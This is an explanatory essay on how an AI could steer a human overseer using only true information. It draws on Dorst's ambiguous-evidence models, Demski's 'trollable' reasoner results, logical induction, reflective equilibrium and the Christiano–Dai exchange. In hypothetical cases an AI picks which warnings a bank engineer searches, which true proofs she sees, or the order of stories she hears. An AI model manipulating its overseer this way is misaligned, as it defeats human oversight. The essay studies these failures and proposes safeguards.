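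A difference in ability like this could come from experience, since part of becoming convinced of something is learning to answer objections to it. Dorst told MIT News that people move in opposite directions because they "selectively look for flaws in different places".

His other simulation concerns group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. It assumes that people find it easier to tell that a good argument is good than that a bad one is bad. For example, "Jack has a gun every weekend, and it was Monday, so he had no gun" can sound fine at first, although he might have one on weekdays too. Each simulated person saw a hundred arguments, either all for a claim or all against it. Average confidence in the claim rose from 50% to 65% in the first group and fell to 33% in the second.

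Careful scrutiny did not always remove the effect. Dorst reran the simulation with people who looked for a flaw in every argument for the claim. Their confidence in the claim stayed at about 50% if they found every flaw, and rose to about 65%, as it did without scrutiny, if they never found any. If they found some of the flaws, it ended up at 55% when failing to find one added only a little ambiguity, and at 46% when it added a lot. Telling an overseer to be more critical of an AI's arguments could therefore reduce a drift in the AI's favour or reverse it.

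### Whether the drift is a mistake

A standard Bayesian can reply that finding no word is itself evidence. If the string also feels word-like, that feeling is more evidence, and Haley should decide beforehand how much it would mean. Suppose a string feels word-like to her in two thirds of the cases where she misses a word and in one third of those where no word fits. If she finds nothing, her credence in a word should be 1/2 when the string feels word-like and 1/5 when it doesn't. Her average later credence is then

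1/4 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/2,

so the drift has gone. On this view, ambiguity is only a sign that someone has not specified what Haley observes or what she believed beforehand. Dorst's model gets its drift by making word-likeness match the truth perfectly and then denying her the use of it.

Dorst answers that this reply assumes people can identify with certainty whatever they can respond to. People can be humble without knowing that they are, and understand an argument without being sure they have understood it. In the same way, Haley's credence might respond correctly to a string that she couldn't confidently call word-like. Dorst also rejects the complaint that comparing his update with the standard one is unfair because his distinguishes more cases. He thinks this complaint relies on the same assumption.

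A bookmaker might seem able to exploit the drift. Before the puzzle, he pays Haley 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Afterwards he buys one that pays $1 if it landed tails, at whatever price matches her new credence. The second ticket costs about 42 cents on average, so he pays an average of 92 cents for a certain dollar. Dorst's value condition rules out guaranteed losses only from bets whose terms are fixed in advance, and Haley is safe against those. For example, if the bookmaker always offers 48 cents for the tails ticket, she sells only when her credence in tails is below 0.48. In the model that happens only when the coin landed heads, so she never has to pay out.

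But a bookmaker who asked for her credence and offered bets at matching odds would still profit on average, unless she treated her own credence as evidence about whether there was a word. The standard Bayesian thinks she should do this. A real overseer can do something similar by writing down her credences on practice questions and later checking how often she was right.

Before Dorst's paper, the philosopher Bernhard Salow had used cases of this kind to argue that evidence cannot be ambiguous. In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if they like him, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall in good conditions gives conclusive evidence that it is red. On their view, someone fooled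 by the light learns only that the wall looks red, and can't tell that he lacks the better evidence. If they are right, looking at the wall could make Salow certain that his colleagues like him and could never make him less confident. If he started out 50% confident, his confidence after looking would average 75%.

Salow thinks it is obvious that nobody could reassure himself this way. He argues more generally that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry by controlling what evidence it produces, because knowing about the bias changes what the evidence means. He concludes that a person's evidence always settles what is and is not part of it, which rules out cases like the wall.

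In a stronger version, the friend shows him a red wall and plays a real bird call if he is popular. If he is not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake. On the view Salow attacks, if he was unpopular he could rule out only one of the two ways of being unpopular, so his credence that he is popular would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If he was popular, he could rule out both, and his credence would rise to 1.

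The value condition excludes this second case, because anyone who is sure that her credence should end up at 2/3 or more must already be at 2/3. It doesn't exclude the simple wall, which has the same structure as Dorst's first example of a valuable update. In that example, a credence goes from 1/2 to 1 in a good case and stays at 1/2 in a bad one. Dorst therefore has to accept the possibility that Salow finds absurd. In his favour, people do seem able to predict their own changes of mind. Most would expect to be more worried after searching the internet for an hour for the cause of a strange pain. Salow can answer that this happens because people fail to allow for how their evidence was selected.

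Salow and Dorst disagree less than it first appears. Salow leaves open whether people can bias "armchair" inquiry, in which they work out what their existing evidence supports. Searching one's memory for a word looks like this kind of inquiry. He also sets aside cases where a person expects to lose relevant information, and Dorst's long series depends on forgetting. Salow's *Elusive Externalism* argues that a person's evidence can fail to settle what it includes, but that no rational person can suspect this of their own evidence. On that view, Haley's doubts would be irrational even if ambiguous evidence existed.

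The dispute has continued since 2023. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst repeats that standard rational models can explain many features of polarization but not predictable changes in belief. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), a paper by economists, mentions his argument alongside others that leave the standard Bayesian framework or define polarization differently, but it stays within that framework.

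Which kind of protection an overseer is missing depends on whether Dorst or his critics are right. If his critics are right, an ideal reasoner would never drift like this, and the danger comes from real people not being ideal. If Dorst is right, an overseer whose only mistake is forgetting details can still approve one step after another until she reaches a conclusion she could have predicted.

### Choosing what the overseer searches for

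Dorst's model suggests how an AI could steer an overseer by directing her search, though he does not discuss this case. Suppose an automatic scanner has flagged a hundred possible faults in the payment program. As far as the engineer knows, each warning is equally likely to be real or a false alarm. For each one, the AI could ask her to look either for a reason it is harmless or for a payment that would trigger the fault.

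With the numbers from the word puzzle, the first request would typically leave her about 97% confident that most of the warnings were false alarms. The second would leave her equally confident that most were real. The AI would not have to hide a warning, lie about one or even know which were real. Each search would make her more accurate about the warning in front of her, so she could have good reasons to approve of the search. This process fails a contradiction test because the persuader can get her to accept either conclusion by choosing which request to make.

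This is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions that may not hold for real warnings. The searches have to be independent, her credence has to respond to hints she can't identify, and she has to forget the details while keeping her overall impression. The last condition is quite realistic for someone who reviews a hundred warnings in a week. One precaution is to keep notes on every warning she could not settle, since in the model she misses the drift only because she loses the evidence that would have kept her in doubt.

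Searching in both directions should also help. Dorst cites experiments in which people still favoured evidence for their own side when told to be accurate or unbiased, but not when they were led to examine both sides equally. The engineer could look for a reason why each warning is harmless and then for a way to trigger it. She could also give the two jobs to different colleagues and have them compare their findings. Dorst expects such exchanges to reduce disagreement but not remove it, because people cannot remember and share everything that shaped their views.

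Even then, the AI might influence which questions she asks. In a 2024 post, *Ideological Bayesians*, Dorst argues that people cannot update on everything they see, so they attend to some questions and ignore others. If the questions they ask depend on what they see, their beliefs can drift in a predictable direction. His example is a professor who is both insightful and aggressive. The professor's fans remember the insights and his critics remember the aggression, though both sat through the same discussions. An AI could presumably exploit this by asking the engineer "Does this part handle errors correctly?" only about the parts that do. She would answer correctly every time and come to think well of the program, unless she also asked why the AI had chosen those parts.

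## How true proofs shown in a chosen order can move beliefs

The payment program's source code determines what it will do with any given list of payments. The AI could give the engineer all of the code and still know a great deal that she doesn't, because it has worked out more of what the code implies. It could then choose which true implications to prove to her. Even if she updates on each one exactly as Bayes' rule requires, the AI may be able to move her credence on a question almost anywhere until somebody settles it.

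### Why a perfect Bayesian learns nothing from a proof

By the laws of probability, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this is, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

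Nobody knows all the logical consequences of what they believe. People can be unsure what a program will output because they haven't had time to work it out, and thinking alone can then change their minds. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, only uncertainty about things people have to observe, such as how a coin landed. Uncertainty about logic also makes people exploitable, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that they don't can sell them bets that are certain to lose. I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free evidence, had recognised the problem by 1950.

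In 2016 Abram Demski, who studies reasoning with limited computing power, found that an obvious repair lets whoever chooses the proofs manipulate the reasoner's beliefs. The repair is to give the reasoner sensible starting credences about mathematical statements and have it update by Bayes' rule whenever somebody proves one.

### How a true statement can halve the odds

Let *x* be the claim that the payment program never loses money, stated precisely enough for someone to prove or refute it. The engineer gives *x* a probability of 50%. The AI has calculated a very distant digit of π and found that it is even. The engineer hasn't calculated it, so she gives it a 50% chance of being even whether or not *x* is true. She therefore gives each of the four combinations (*x* true or false, digit even or odd) a probability of 25%.

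The AI now proves to her that if the program is safe, then the digit is even. This is true because the digit is even whether or not the program is safe. The proof rules out the combination in which the program is safe and the digit is odd. The program is safe in only one of the three remaining combinations, so her credence that the program is safe falls to 1/3. The AI can repeat this with more digits.

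| Statements shown | Odds that the program is safe | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) proves that a persuader can always find statements that work like this. The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about what computer programs do. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms, and a statement is refutable if its denial is a theorem.

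A computer must be able to calculate the reasoner's credences, P. The credences must be coherent, at least under the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and must give every theorem a probability above zero. Let *x* be any statement with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

The persuader first needs a theorem *t* that the reasoner considers no more likely than not given *x*, so that P(*t* | *x*) ≤ 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. If there were none, the reasoner's credence given *x* would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable statement, since the negation of a refutable statement is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable statements by computing whether that credence was above 1/2. But logicians have proved that no program that always gives an answer can classify all of these statements correctly.

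The persuader then shows the reasoner "if *x*, then *t*". This is a theorem because *t* is one. It removes the cases where *x* is true and *t* is false, which make up at least half of the probability of *x*. It removes nothing from the cases where *x* is false, because there the statement holds automatically. The new odds are therefore

P(*x* and *t*) / P(not *x*) ≤ 1/2 × P(*x*) / P(not *x*).

The updated credences meet the same three conditions, so the persuader can find another theorem and halve the odds again.

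To raise the credence, the persuader applies the same trick to the denial of *x*, showing the reasoner "if *c*, then *x*", where *c* is a refutable statement that the reasoner doesn't yet know to be false. Each such implication at least doubles the odds of *x*. Six doublings would take the engineer's credence from 0.11 back through 0.5 to 0.89. Demski shows that for some statements a persuader can keep doing this forever, bringing the credence arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 in turn. A reasoner like this fails the contradiction test badly, even though the persuader never says anything false.

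### Where the trick stops working

Once somebody has proved or refuted *x*, the reasoner's credence in *x* is 1 or 0 and no further theorem can move it. If anyone finds a list of payments that makes the program lose money, the AI can't use this method to restore the engineer's confidence. Until then, a persuader can make the reasoner as wrong as he likes, even about statements that somebody will later prove or refute.

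Exactly what the reasoner updates on makes little difference. In Demski's main version, the reasoner learns that a statement is provable instead of learning the statement itself. That changes which statements' probabilities a persuader can raise or lower, but he still has many to choose from.

Some of these shifts in belief resemble ordinary mathematical judgement. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite collections that most mathematicians accept. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which someone cuts a solid ball into a few pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Learning this might reasonably make a person doubt the axiom. But a persuader could show her the axiom's strangest consequences and leave out the useful ones.

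The order of proofs can mislead a reasoner even without a persuader. Demski worries less about outsiders than about mathematicians "trolling themselves", because their own search for proofs could happen to find theorems in a misleading order. An engineer who studied the code without a persuader would also have to decide what to work out next.

### Why predicting the persuader is not enough

Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where the theorems came from. Allowing for the source works for the digits of π. If the engineer knows that the AI always calculates a digit and then puts the true answer after "if the program is safe", she learns only that the digit is even. This rules out both combinations with an odd digit, so her credence that the program is safe stays at 0.5.

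To reason this way, she needs credences about what the AI will say as well as about mathematics. She might hope to manage with less, by just becoming good at predicting which theorems will come up. Each time the persuader shows "if *x*, then *t*", he multiplies the odds of *x* by P(*t* | *x*), calculated after everything he has already shown. If she predicts most of the theorems, these factors will be close to 1, and perhaps the odds will settle above zero.

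The product of all the factors is zero even if the persuader simply goes through the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, putting "if *x*, then" in front of each. If the product stayed above zero, then from some point on the remaining factors would multiply to more than 1/2. Given *x* and everything shown by then, the reasoner would have a credence above 1/2 in every theorem, and a computer could again use its credences to tell theorems from refutable statements, which is impossible. The credence in *x* therefore falls towards zero as well. Extra computing power helps only if the reasoner proves each theorem before the persuader reaches it and doesn't let the persuader's choices influence what it works on.

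### Eisenstat's untrollable reasoner

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes how a Bayesian reasoner can avoid the problem, using a method Sam Eisenstat found that year. The reasoner has credences about which statements it will see, and in what order. It models them as random draws in which every statement has a fixed, positive weight, skipping any statement that contradicts earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Its credence in *x* is the probability that *x* appears somewhere in this endless sequence. When a persuader proves a statement, the reasoner treats that statement as the next draw.

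While *x* is undecided, nature could always draw it next, so the credence in *x* can't fall below the weight of *x*, however many awkward consequences the AI has shown. For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of the denial of *x*. If both weights are 0.1, the AI might be able to lower the reasoner's credence from 0.5 to 0.11 by halving the odds three times, but it couldn't halve them a fourth time, because the credence would then be 0.06.

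The credences also settle in the long run, at values that depend on which statements the reasoner eventually sees but not on their order. A persuader who must eventually show every theorem therefore cannot influence the final values, though one who can withhold some theorems forever might be able to.

This protection is weak for almost all statements, because the weights add up to 1 and so almost all of them are tiny. At most ten statements can have a weight of 0.1 or more. When a statement's weight is tiny, its credence is guaranteed only to stay between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so a persuader may be able to move it a long way before it settles.

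Another drawback of this stability is that the reasoner never learns anything about the persuader. After a thousand theorems that all begin "if the program is safe", it still expects the next statement to be drawn using the original weights. A person would have noticed the pattern much earlier and started to wonder what the AI was trying to do.

### What Demski proved about filtered evidence

One might try to improve Eisenstat's reasoner by letting it learn how the speaker chooses what to say. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, shows that there is a limit to this. His informal proof concerns a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker. Demski argues that the listener can't meet all of these conditions at once:

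- The listener gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- The listener believes the speaker is honest, so on hearing a statement becomes certain that it is true.
- The listener's credences in a statement and in its denial never add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate the listener's credences.

The proof uses the same impossibility as before. By the first condition, the listener thinks the speaker might be listing all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. If the speaker keeps doing so, the listener's credence in this hypothesis can rise above 1/2. But if the hypothesis is true, the speaker will eventually state every theorem, and the listener believes whatever the speaker states. The listener must therefore already have a credence above 1/2 in every theorem, and so below 1/2 in every refutable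 statement, but no computer could calculate such credences.

The speaker in this argument can be simple, and can work so slowly that the listener can easily predict its next remark. But a Bayesian who accepts a hypothesis must immediately accept everything it implies, including what the speaker will say in a million years.

Demski's result means that no computable Bayesian can allow for every selection policy a program could follow while also trusting the speaker completely and avoiding contradictions. It does not show that an honest speaker will mislead the listener, or that allowing for selection is hopeless. In the earlier example, the engineer could work out what five passes meant when the AI had picked them from ten tests, because she was considering only a few simple policies. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the problem by using a single, very simple theory of the speaker. Another solution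 is to tolerate some contradictions for a while.

### Credences as market prices

That is roughly what Garrabrant and colleagues do in *Logical Induction*. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.3 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Every day a source of proofs adds to the list of theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. It is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. (An efficient strategy is one whose daily computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days.)

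*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this theory the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. It points out that a market paying only for proofs would measure only whether statements can be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues' market also rewards traders for spotting inconsistent prices. If at least one of two statements must be true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least a dollar even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

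A logical inductor exists for any source of proofs that a computer program could reproduce, including one that presents theorems in a deliberately misleading order. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in every statement eventually settles. If a persuader could keep moving a credence between 0.11 and 0.5 forever, a trader could buy at 11 cents, sell at 50 and make 39 cents each time, without having more than 11 cents at risk. Theorems end up with a credence of 1, refutable statements with 0, and all other statements with a value in between.

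A logical inductor can update on each new theorem by conditional probability, as Demski's reasoner does. Unlike Demski's reasoner, which only updates on what it is shown, the inductor also keeps revising the credences it started from.

These results are of little help with a decision that is due soon. A reasoner could set every credence to zero on the 23rd day, recover on the 24th and still count as a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate when the credence in a provable statement will get close to 1 and stay there, and they say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Credences converge for each order of proofs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that different orders lead to the same credence in a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved.

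Logical inductors can also learn to trust a source's claims before they can check them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims that he began to believe the rest. If an efficient method generates an endless series of theorems, a logical inductor will eventually believe each one soon after it appears, even if the proof would take centuries. This result holds only if every claim in the series is a theorem, so it gives the engineer no assurance about an AI that makes a thousand true claims and then a false one.

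### How much this matters for a human overseer

A real engineer who heard that the digit must be even if the program is safe would probably ask what π had to do with payments. If she read the proof, she would see that it shows the digit is even without relying on the program, and her credence that the program is safe would return to 0.5. The reasoner in the theorem can't make this correction, because it learns each statement but not its proof.

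About a month after the original result, Demski called the kind of coherence he had assumed a "highly questionable" model of limited rationality (*Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski, 2016). People's credences aren't coherent even in the simpler sense that Garrabrant's version requires, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to people and isn't evidence that anyone could steer them this way in practice.

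The difficulty of finding suitable theorems also matters. To mislead the formal reasoner, the AI only has to do calculations that the reasoner hasn't done, and computing distant digits of π is enough. To mislead a person, it needs true statements that seem relevant to her, that she can't already judge, and that push her in the intended direction. The theorem shows that suitable statements exist for a coherent reasoner, but not how long they would take to find or whether a person would care about them. Demski hoped for a reasoner that could be misled only by someone with more computing power, though he thought such a result unlikely. Even that result wouldn't reassure the engineer, because the AI can calculate far more than she can.

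The trick is more plausible in its upward form, "if *c*, then *x*", because engineers use statements like this all the time. Suppose the AI proves that the program never loses money if it locks an account throughout every transfer. The proof is valid, but the program releases the lock too early. If the engineer thought that even an unsafe program had a 50% chance of holding the lock throughout, the proof should raise her credence that the program is safe from 0.5 to 0.67. Five such proofs, each with a different condition that she can't judge and that happens to be false, would raise it to 0.97.

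She is better placed than the formal reasoner here because she can ask whether the conditions hold. She might also wonder why the AI keeps proving what would follow from the lock but never proves that the program keeps it. If she insists on that proof too, the AI can't supply a valid one, though she would still have to spot the flaw in whatever it offered instead.

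## What a person would reject on reflection

The engineer at the bank will probably never spend a month going through the payment program with a critical colleague, so it isn't obvious what could make it true that she would reject her verdict if she did. This hardly matters if the question is whether the program loses money, because the answer doesn't depend on what she would come to think. It matters much more for questions about what the bank ought to do, since some philosophers think the right answer just is whatever careful reflection would lead to.

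### Fitting judgements and principles together

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they fit our judgements about particular inferences (*Reflective Equilibrium*, Encyclopedia.com). John Rawls applied the same idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium.

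The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method of reflection that starts with a person's considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, until they all agree. In the "narrow" version, she only makes the views she began with consistent. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it, though he doubted that anyone could finish doing this.

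For example, the engineer may believe that the bank should never release a program that could lose a customer's savings, and also that it should use the program if the program makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. The staff sometimes lose savings too, so she has to amend one of these beliefs. On this account, she would reject her verdict on reflection if it did not survive all such adjustments.

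Richard Brandt objected that beliefs can fit together and still be fiction. Someone who starts out firmly convinced that morality requires random killing might still believe it in reflective equilibrium. Defenders of the method reply that a view someone still holds after considering all the relevant arguments has at least something in its favour.

Rawls himself raised a difficulty that matters more for steering. He accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which one she reaches. He set the issue aside, but an overseer can't do that if a persuader controls the course of reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic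 reduced the effect. A defender of the method can answer that people should try to compensate for this effect, but they can know that order matters without knowing which order is right.

### Asking a better-informed self

Ideal-adviser theories appeal to an imaginary person instead of a process. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if, with full and vivid information about herself and her situation and no errors in reasoning, she would want her actual self to want it. The adviser's wishes concern the actual person's circumstances, so a fully informed engineer would want her less informed self to run tests, even though she would have no use for them herself. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gave a similar account of what people have reason to do. He also held that when people talk about such reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would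 end up agreeing.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that to compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Some lives depend on ignorance, such as that of an Amish person who has never heard of the alternatives, and a fully informed adviser can't experience them as that person does. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but then the early ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and then remember them all at once, but it is unclear why anyone should trust her judgement after such a shock. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life takes a particular character, and that no single person could have every character required. An adviser who had changed enough to appreciate every life might be so unlike the original person that her advice would carry no special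 authority.

These objections matter little when the question is whether the code loses money, because a fully informed engineer would know the answer. They are more serious for questions such as how much risk to accept or whether the program should replace the bank's staff.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, illustrates how strange the adviser could be by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate mirror-like machines. He says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but he can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information wouldn't settle everything for galaxy Joe either. If facts alone don't determine what people should value, they also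 don't determine how people should resolve a conflict between two things they value.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that an AI far more intelligent than people should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer maturing together. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

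Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation of someone's wishes can be doubtful. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only as long as he doesn't have one. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and would leave options open elsewhere. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop instead of guessing. Yudkowsky would also let distant future selves forbid things much more readily than demand things that nobody today can understand.

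He sets a stricter rule for people. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's disagreement is final, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. The engineer could hold an AI to the same rule. If it told her that she would agree with it after enough thought, she could ignore that prediction until she did agree. The rule would stop the AI from overruling her, but the AI could still persuade her.

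### One answer, several answers or none

Yudkowsky allowed that different definitions of volition might all lead to one endpoint, or to several that each look best by their own standards. He was content with several, as long as they were nice places to live. The difference matters for an overseer because it changes what a persuader can do to her.

Suppose the payment program can freeze accounts that look suspicious, and the engineer must recommend whether to let it do so without asking a person. She hears two true stories. In one, an automatic freeze would have stopped a fraudster from taking a pensioner's savings. In the other, an automatic freeze left a nurse unable to pay her rent. The engineer adopts a principle based on whichever story she hears first. A story normally shifts her view by three points, but by only one if it conflicts with a principle she already holds.

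| Order | First story | Second story | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner, then nurse | +3 | −1 | +2 | Freeze automatically |
| Nurse, then pensioner | −3 | +1 | −2 | Ask a person first |

If she hears about the pensioner first, she concludes that the bank should prevent as much loss as it can, and the nurse's trouble seems acceptable. If she hears about the nurse first, she concludes that the bank must not lock innocent people out of their accounts, and the pensioner's loss seems to be the fraudster's fault. She hears both stories either way and makes no logical mistake. Going over them again doesn't help, because she still weighs them by the same principle. An ideal Bayesian answering a question of fact would not have this problem, since updating on the same two pieces of evidence gives the same credence in either order.

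Suppose instead that every acceptable way of reflecting would lead the engineer to want a person to approve each freeze. If the AI talks her into automatic freezing, it has steered her to a conclusion she would reject on reflection. If the AI favored human approval all along and talks her into requiring it, it has still steered her, but she would keep that conclusion on reflection.

When the order of the stories decides her verdict, as in the table, there is no single fact about whether she would reject automatic freezing on reflection. An AI that tells her about the pensioner first to get her to choose automatic freezing is steering her, even if she would always be satisfied with her verdict. She could complain that the AI made a choice that was hers to make. If she had heard the stories in that order by chance, she would have reached the same verdict without anyone steering her. To find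 out whether order matters, she could ask a colleague to hear the stories in the opposite order. If they disagreed, she would know that the AI could have obtained either answer.

Even then, a person may reject some conclusions, such as freezing all accounts permanently, whatever order they consider the arguments in. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks.

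She might also never settle. Each new story might change her mind again, just as a persuader can move the credence of some of Demski's reasoners up and down forever. Her verdict would then depend on when she stopped, and an AI could steer her by asking for her signature at the right moment. She could protect herself by fixing the date of her decision in advance, or by choosing a policy that the bank can easily reverse.

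### Which kinds of reflection count

What a person would reject on reflection depends on which ways of reflecting are acceptable. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he read it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, but now he would call that brainwashing. It isn't clear whether his reflection should include reading the novel.

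One test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any content. If a speaker can convince people of anything, his convincing them of a particular claim is little evidence that it is true. The contradiction test relies on the same idea. But Carlsmith notes that people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel, by contrast, may persuade only because of its particular content. If it could convert altruists to egoism but not egoists to altruism, it would pass a contradiction test.

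The person's present views could decide which reflection counts, but she may be torn about that as well, and she could never discover that those views were mistaken. If her views after reflection decide, the account is circular. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap": almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. Approval can be easy to produce in practice too, since experiments on "choice blindness" have found people defending choices they never made.

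A persuader who supplies the material for reflection can help a mistaken conclusion survive it. Suppose the engineer does take her month. If she chooses what to study, a correct verdict survives the month 95% of the time and a mistaken one 30%. If she started out 50% confident, she should be 76% confident in a verdict that survives. Now suppose the AI picks the files, summarises them and drafts her colleague's objections, so that a mistaken verdict survives 90% of the time, while a correct one still survives 95%. She should then be only 51% confident in a verdict that survives. She could spend another month checking whether the AI chose fairly, but if it also supplied the material for that check, she would have the same problem.

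Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, suggested that a background theory gives a moral principle extra support only if the theory doesn't rest on the same judgements as the principle. Similarly, the engineer learns more from her month of reflection if some of the material would have reached her regardless of the AI's goals.

The overseer can always find another check to add, even when nobody is trying to deceive her. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, then wonders why not a hundred copies or a billion years. One reader of *On the limits of idealized values* proposed taking small steps instead, starting with the most obvious improvements, with the person approving each new step after taking the last. People usually improve their judgement this way, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because in Dorst's model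 a series of approved steps leads to a predictable conclusion.

Carlsmith ends by rejecting the search for a final authority. He would treat his possible selves as advisers and decide for himself how much to listen to them. An overseer who took this approach would have no standard for showing that someone had steered her, though it may be a sensible way to live.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

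Commenting on a story by Paul Christiano about how AI development could go wrong, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and philosophy, asked how people would avoid being persuaded by AI. Christiano expected automated systems to look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will influence him for a reason he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable AI on his side can predict this too and warn him. Senders would also have to put down deposits or accept legal liability, so attacks would cost them something.

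Dai then imagined telling his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for a very long time, until Christiano believed some moral theory and began to spread it. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation about philosophy. The AI might convince Christiano of a false claim whose error neither he nor his own AI could detect. Dai thought they could rule this out only if they knew which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy, and nobody knows that yet.

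Dai also considered a filter that would flag anything he would be unlikely to say of his own accord. But people change their minds in unexpected ways, and the filter would flag them as attackers when they did. Moral progress would depend on which views the filters predicted people would hold. If the filters were poor, people might be unable to work together to improve them, because nobody could tell a sincere suggestion from an attack.

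Christiano said he had been thinking about attacks on people going about their ordinary business. He would rather postpone the hard moral questions until the dangerous period was over, and meanwhile tell his AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people would not wait and would keep arguing online without protection.

He also offered a simple model in which *X* is the judgement he would reach by ideal deliberation, *X*′ is the judgement he actually reaches, and *X*″ is his AI's best guess about *X*. An attacker sends him a message to distort *X*′. If his AI has all the attacker's information, it can allow for the message, and the attacker can't predict which way *X*″ will move. This is the martingale property applied to the AI's estimate. If the message shifts *X*′ in a predictable direction, the AI treats *X*′ as a less reliable sign of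 *X*, which it can do without finding the flaw in the message's argument.

Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, for instance, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defending AI doesn't. The defender also sees only the messages the attacker sends, not those it discarded. Suppose 50% of the natural remarks in a conversation favour a moral theory if it is false, and 90% do if it is true. An attacker who thinks of five remarks each time, and sends one that favours the theory if it can, will produce ten favourable remarks in a row 73% of the time even if the theory is false. An honest speaker would do so about 35% of the time if the theory were true, but only about once in a thousand conversations if it were false. From ten such remarks, the defender can therefore rule out an honest conversation about a false theory, but can't easily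 tell an attack from an honest conversation about a true one.

Christiano's model addresses much of Dai's objection, because it protects decisions even when nobody can refute the argument. But an AI that discounts what Christiano concluded from suspicious messages will also discount what he learned from any that were sincere. The model also assumes that *X* exists. If ideal deliberation could reach several different conclusions, as in the example of the frozen accounts, there is no single judgement for the AI to estimate.

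### Whether people would agree about facts

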